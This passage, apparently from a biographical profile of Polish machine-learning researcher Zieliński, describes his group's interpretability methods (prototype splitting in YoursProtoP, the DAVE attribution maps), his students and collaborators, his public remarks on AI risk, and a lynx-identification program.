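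That mixing is common. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, list a measure called purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show its most frequent body part. It is 0.44 for ProtoPNet and only 0.35 for ProtoPool, so a typical ProtoPool prototype shows its main body part in about a third of its best matches. Their own method, YoursProtoP, lets users repair such prototypes in a PIP-Net:

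  1. The user looks at a prototype's patches and decides whether they show more than one thing, for instance heads and wings.
  2. If so, the user labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else.
  3. The program copies the prototype and trains one copy on each concept, while the other prototypes stay fixed.

Fifty-four people tested the splitting method, 18 each on birds, cars and pets. Each group worked on ten prototypes that an automatic search had picked as the most mixed, so the results don't describe typical prototypes. On average, participants judged 91.7% of the ten bird prototypes inconsistent and found 88.3% of the split ones more consistent than before. For pets, the figures were 70.6% and 80.4%. The work took six to ten minutes on average. In a separate test with automatic splitting, the purity of the ten bird prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at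 84.3%. On a synthetic collection, however, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

It is unclear how much the result depends on the individual user. On birds, users agreed with one another on 89% of the labels and with the automatic search on 92%, which suggests that a program could do most of this work without them. On pets, agreement between users was only 50%, perhaps because some prototypes mixed more than two things, which the method can't yet handle in one step. The participants judged how consistent the patches looked, but they weren't asked to predict the network's decisions, the test on which ProtoPool had done badly.

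### DAVE and the return to post-hoc explanation

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attribution map to show which parts of an image influenced the output of an existing, ordinary vision transformer, a case where prototype networks don't help. Zieliński and Jacek Tabor co-wrote the paper with colleagues including researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany.

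Many attribution maps start from the gradient, which gives for each pixel the amount by which the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. In transformers these maps tend to be noisy and often show a grid, a trace of the way the network cuts up the image. Wróbel and colleagues trace much of the noise to the structure of the layers. Apart from a constant, each layer multiplies its input X by weights L(X), and these weights themselves depend on the input. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

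derivative = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) · X.

The first part, the "effective transformation", is what the layer does to this particular image. The second is how much the layer's behaviour would change for a slightly different image, and it can be much larger than the first. For example, a layer with a single input x and the weight 2 + 0.01 sin(1000x) roughly doubles its input, because the weight stays between 1.99 and 2.01. But the second part of its derivative is 10x cos(1000x), which swings between about −10 and 10 near x = 1. A map based on the full gradient would mostly show that swing.

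DAVE drops the second part in every layer and multiplies the remaining transformations together, which still leaves the grid. To remove it, DAVE rotates the image by a small random angle, computes the map, and turns the map back. It also adds a little random noise to each copy to suppress unstable details. It then averages 50 such maps. The bird's features return to the same place each time, but the grid comes from the network, so it ends up at a different angle in each map and averages out. Finally, DAVE multiplies the averaged map by the pixel values.

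Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in which boxes mark the objects. The table shows how often the strongest point of the map fell on the right object, and how much of the map lay inside that object's box. "Best other" is the highest score among six existing methods.

| Transformer | Strongest point: DAVE | Strongest point: best other | Share inside box: DAVE | Share inside box: best other |
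|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.2% | 58.4% | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| DeiT-B | 63.5% | 55.5% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.8% | 53.8% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| DINO-B | 51.3% | 50.0% | 83.4% | 82.3% |

DAVE is ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, by a wide margin in two. But a map that highlights the object doesn't necessarily show what the network relied on, since the network may have recognised a boat by the water around it. In a second, more relevant test, the researchers deleted pixels in order, starting with those the map marked as least important, and measured the network's confidence in its answer. Confidence held up best with DAVE on both transformers for which they show results.

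DAVE needs about 50 passes through the network to produce one map, and someone has to choose the range of rotations by hand. Because it drops the second part of the gradient, it may also understate the importance of a pixel that matters mainly by redirecting the network's attention to another part of the image. Averaging over altered copies recovers some of that effect.

The group's recent work includes DAVE, a post-hoc explanation method, as well as models that are interpretable by design. Adam Wróbel and colleagues applied DAVE to B-cos networks, which another group designed with built-in explanations, and its maps located objects better than those explanations did. *DAVE* and *ProtoQuant* are both dated 9 February 2026, and Zieliński, Wróbel and Dawid Rymarczyk worked on both. In *ProtoQuant* they still argue for built-in explanations, for much the same reasons as in the ProtoPShare paper.

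## Whom has he trained and worked with, and what has he said about AI in public?

### Doctoral students

Zieliński is often the last author on papers whose first author is a more junior researcher. In machine learning, the last place usually goes to a senior researcher, but that person didn't necessarily supervise the first author's doctorate. Zieliński has worked with Dawid Rymarczyk, Adriana Borowa, Adam Pardyl, Mikołaj Sacha, Marcin Przewięźlikowski and Adam Wróbel. No known thesis record, university page or personal page lists him as the supervisor of any of them, though he probably supervised Rymarczyk.

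Rymarczyk's thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Parts for Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Learning*, consists of five published papers and a guide to them. The formal procedure opened on 6 June 2023 and closed on 25 April 2024, according to the Jagiellonian University's *dr inż. Dawid Rymarczyk*. Morawiecki (2023), one of the reviewers, gives each paper's author list in *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej*. Zieliński is the last author on four: ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, ProtoMIL and the paper on kernel self-attention. He is not listed on the fifth, which is about ProGReST, a model that predicts a molecule's properties and shows which part of its structure the prediction depends on.

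Rymarczyk was also an investigator on three grants that Zieliński led, including the drug discovery project that runs until 2028. But his web page, *My contributions*, also lists three of Jacek Tabor's grants, and Tabor co-wrote three of the thesis papers. Zieliński may have supervised the thesis alone or with Tabor.

All three reviewers recommended the thesis for distinction but also raised objections. Woźniak (2023), in *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej*, pointed out that Rymarczyk's stated aim, to show that prototypes and attention can make machine learning more transparent and trustworthy, was so general that any result would satisfy it. He found no objective measures of how good the explanations were. He also asked why Rymarczyk had reported standard deviations for some experiments but run no statistical tests, which is a fair question when gains are as small as those from kernel self-attention.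 Samek (2023), in *Report for the Dissertation*, wanted a discussion of the methods' limitations and a clearer connection to other work on explainable AI. Woźniak had also noted that the thesis left out related work, including papers from Samek's group.

Rymarczyk and Zieliński published two papers on measurement in 2024. One, with Sacha as first author, presents the spatial misalignment benchmark. The other, written with Szymon Opłatek, re-examines FunnyBirds, a framework for evaluating explanations, as it applies to prototype networks.

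The Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence reports that Rymarczyk was later a finalist in the Polish Artificial Intelligence Society's competition for the best Polish doctoral dissertation in AI. He had worked at Ardigen since 2017, long before he finished his doctorate, and Ardigen's *Dawid Rymarczyk, PhD* lists him as Director of AI Solutions. He has continued to do research with Zieliński, and in 2026 he was the corresponding author of the paper on DAVE, the group's method for making attribution maps.

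Working with Zieliński does not prove that someone was his student. Marcin Przewięźlikowski works with him on a system for identifying lynx, but Przewięźlikowski's web page lists Marek Śmieja as his supervisor and Tomasz Trzciński as the leader of his group at IDEAS NCBR. Pardyl also belonged to Trzciński's group. Wróbel, the first author of the DAVE paper, was a doctoral student in May 2026, according to Radio Kraków's *Co „widzi” chatbot?*. Nauka w Polsce's *Naukowcy opracowali metodę, która pozwala lepiej zrozumieć decyzje modeli AI* (2026) gave his title as "dr" on 29 June, so he may have received his doctorate in between. The only evidence that Zieliński trained Sacha or Borowa, who led the work on bacterial clones, is papers they wrote with him.

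### Collaborators

Zieliński's collaborators have mostly changed with his subjects. In topology he worked with Matthias Zeppelzauer and Mateusz Juda. The Jagiellonian University lists a paper from 2016, the year his topology grant began, in which the three of them and Markus Seidl used topological descriptors to analyse 3D surfaces. He later tested the persistence bag-of-words on surface texture, among other things.

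Monika Brzychczy-Włoch co-wrote the 2017 paper on bacteria and the 2020 paper on fungi, bringing the expertise needed to grow, stain and identify the organisms. According to the National Science Centre's summary of a grant that Rymarczyk led, he planned to train prototype networks on her data, including the fungi images, and then check whether the explanations helped to define the differences between classes. Another paper she co-wrote, which the computer science bibliography dblp dates to 2023, deals with images that show several species of bacteria together, which are harder to identify than the one species in a pure sample.

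Tabor and Łukasz Struski contributed to the machine learning in the prototype networks, though the published records don't show who had which idea. In a presentation, Struski (2024) described ProtoPShare as the joint contribution of Rymarczyk, Tabor, Zieliński and himself. His slides list the same two weaknesses of ProtoPNet that Zieliński (2023) had listed in a March 2023 seminar. Tabor also led larger projects that supported members of the group, including one on biologically inspired neural networks from 2020 to 2023.

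Koryna Lewandowska's role is less well documented. She co-authored ProtoPool, LucidPPN and the longer paper on visual probing, which all deal with how people perceive or understand what a network has learned. She presumably helped design user studies such as the one for ProtoPool, but the publication lists show only that she was an author.

Zieliński's links with Trzciński and Bartłomiej Twardowski go beyond IDEAS NCBR. Trzciński co-wrote the first visual probing paper in 2021 and later worked with Zieliński on choosing where a machine should look next. Twardowski's papers with Zieliński are about continual learning. They include ICICLE, co-written with Joost van de Weijer, which adapts prototype networks to new tasks. In 2024 Trzciński, Twardowski and Zieliński published *Divide and not forget* with three others. Their method keeps several "expert" networks and trains only selected ones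 on new material, so the rest retain what they have learned.

The Max Planck Institute for Informatics is a more recent partner. The Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence announced DAVE as a joint result on 8 May 2026. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, chose the paper as one of 536 spotlights from 23,918 submissions, according to Nauka w Polsce. The team has since begun extending the method to models that process text.

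### Public statements about AI

Zieliński makes his most detailed public case for his research in the summaries of his two National Science Centre grants. In the summary of the project that began in 2023, he links the two problems it addresses, wasted energy and distrust, to the wide use of AI, and he counts the electricity needed to run models as well as to train them. He also wants models that can learn without huge labelled datasets, which are especially expensive in medicine. He planned to test whether explanations make doctors trust a model rather than assume that they do.

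Zieliński makes the energy argument more strongly in the later summary, on computer vision for autonomous machines, where he calls environmental issues extremely important to the development of machine learning. The National Science Centre's text contains no estimate of the electricity saved. He also expects more efficient models to make more applications possible, and those would use up part of the saving.

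He returned to the problem of trust in May 2026, when he and Wróbel spoke to Radio Kraków about DAVE. He said researchers can analyse how a publicly available model reaches a decision, but not a closed one such as ChatGPT. He warned that chatbots sometimes make correct decisions for the wrong reasons. He also said that different models may have different biases or restrictions, and gave the example of Chinese models that answer questions about Tiananmen Square in line with the Chinese authorities' position. "We should understand what is going on there," he said.

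The Tiananmen answers are a good example of why someone might want to look inside a model, but DAVE can't explain them because they are text and its published version works on images. The same mismatch appears in the center's own announcement, which calls DAVE a method for analysing chatbot decisions.

Zieliński was more exact in June, telling the Polish Press Agency that the method is meant to indicate which parts of an image mattered most for a particular decision. In the same article, Nauka w Polsce quotes Rymarczyk as saying that experts in high-risk fields could use the method to judge whether a model relies on relevant or accidental features. Zieliński's description is safer, because a radiologist can see from a map that the edge of a bone mattered, but she still has to work out whether the model responded to an erosion there or to a flaw in the X-ray.

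In another interview in 2026, on Radio Kraków's *Sztuczna inteligencja*, Zieliński said, "We should pay more attention to how we protect ourselves against artificial intelligence." The conversation covered the abilities of current models, cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. The headline also calls AI "one of the most serious threats", but the station doesn't attribute those words to him by name.

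The fourth Machine Learning Summer School opened at the Jagiellonian University on 29 June 2026, with 100 doctoral students of 31 nationalities and 20 hours of lectures on the reliability and safety of AI. Radio Kraków reported Zieliński as saying that experts think AI probably carried out an attack on a girls' school in Iran a few months earlier. He said this had not been officially confirmed, and he gave no evidence of his own. The report also describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military use, and autonomous weapons in Ukraine and the Middle East, but those passages are the station's and don't show what Zieliński thinks about either subject.

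He has no documented position on AI alignment, the problem of making very capable systems pursue the goals people intend.

Zieliński has also spoken on TOK FM radio about the end of dominance in the AI market, and on regional television about AI in public offices. The Jagiellonian Center for Artificial Intelligence lists these appearances on its website, together with a *Forum Akademickie* article on how 20 million złoty a year could strengthen Polish AI research. The Center doesn't name him as the article's author, so the link is not evidence of his views on research funding.

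### Identifying lynx

The application that Zieliński promoted most in 2026 was a program that identifies individual lynx in the Polish Carpathians. Biologists at the Jagiellonian University have studied large mammals with Gorce National Park since 2000 and with Babia Góra National Park for about seven years. The two parks now have several dozen camera traps. To count the lynx and learn where each one lives, the biologists have to identify the animal in each photo or video. Every lynx has its own pattern of spots, but comparing the patterns by eye is slow.

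In an interview with Radio Kraków (2026) in June, Zieliński explained how the program does it:

  1. It finds the frames of the film in which the lynx is easiest to see.
  2. It traces the animal's outline and removes the background.
  3. A trained model finds and describes distinctive features, such as spots on the fur.
  4. The program searches a database of known lynx for animals with similar features in a similar arrangement.
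  5. It suggests the closest matches and marks the features that led to each suggestion.

The whole process takes one or two minutes. Zieliński said that removing the background ensures that the program recognises the lynx and not something else in the picture. Because a camera trap stays in one place and a lynx keeps to a territory, a model could otherwise do quite well by learning which lynx usually walks past which tree. His group had faced a similar problem with fungi, where a network could learn what a particular slide looked like.

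The program offers five candidates, and Zieliński told Radio Kraków that the right animal is among them in 95% of cases. The researchers have recognised 52 lynx in Gorce from recordings made between 2014 and 2026. If the database held only those 52, five names picked at random would include the right one about 10% of the time, so the program does much better than chance. The 95% figure doesn't show how often the first suggestion is right. It also can't apply to a lynx that is new to the database, since all five suggestions are then wrong. A biologist who accepted one of them would undercount the population, but she could notice the mistake by checking the marked spots.

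The researchers hope to bring in other national parks where the Carpathian lynx lives. The university's Faculty of Biology has also signed an agreement with the regional state forest authority in Krosno, mainly for research on lynx and wildcats.
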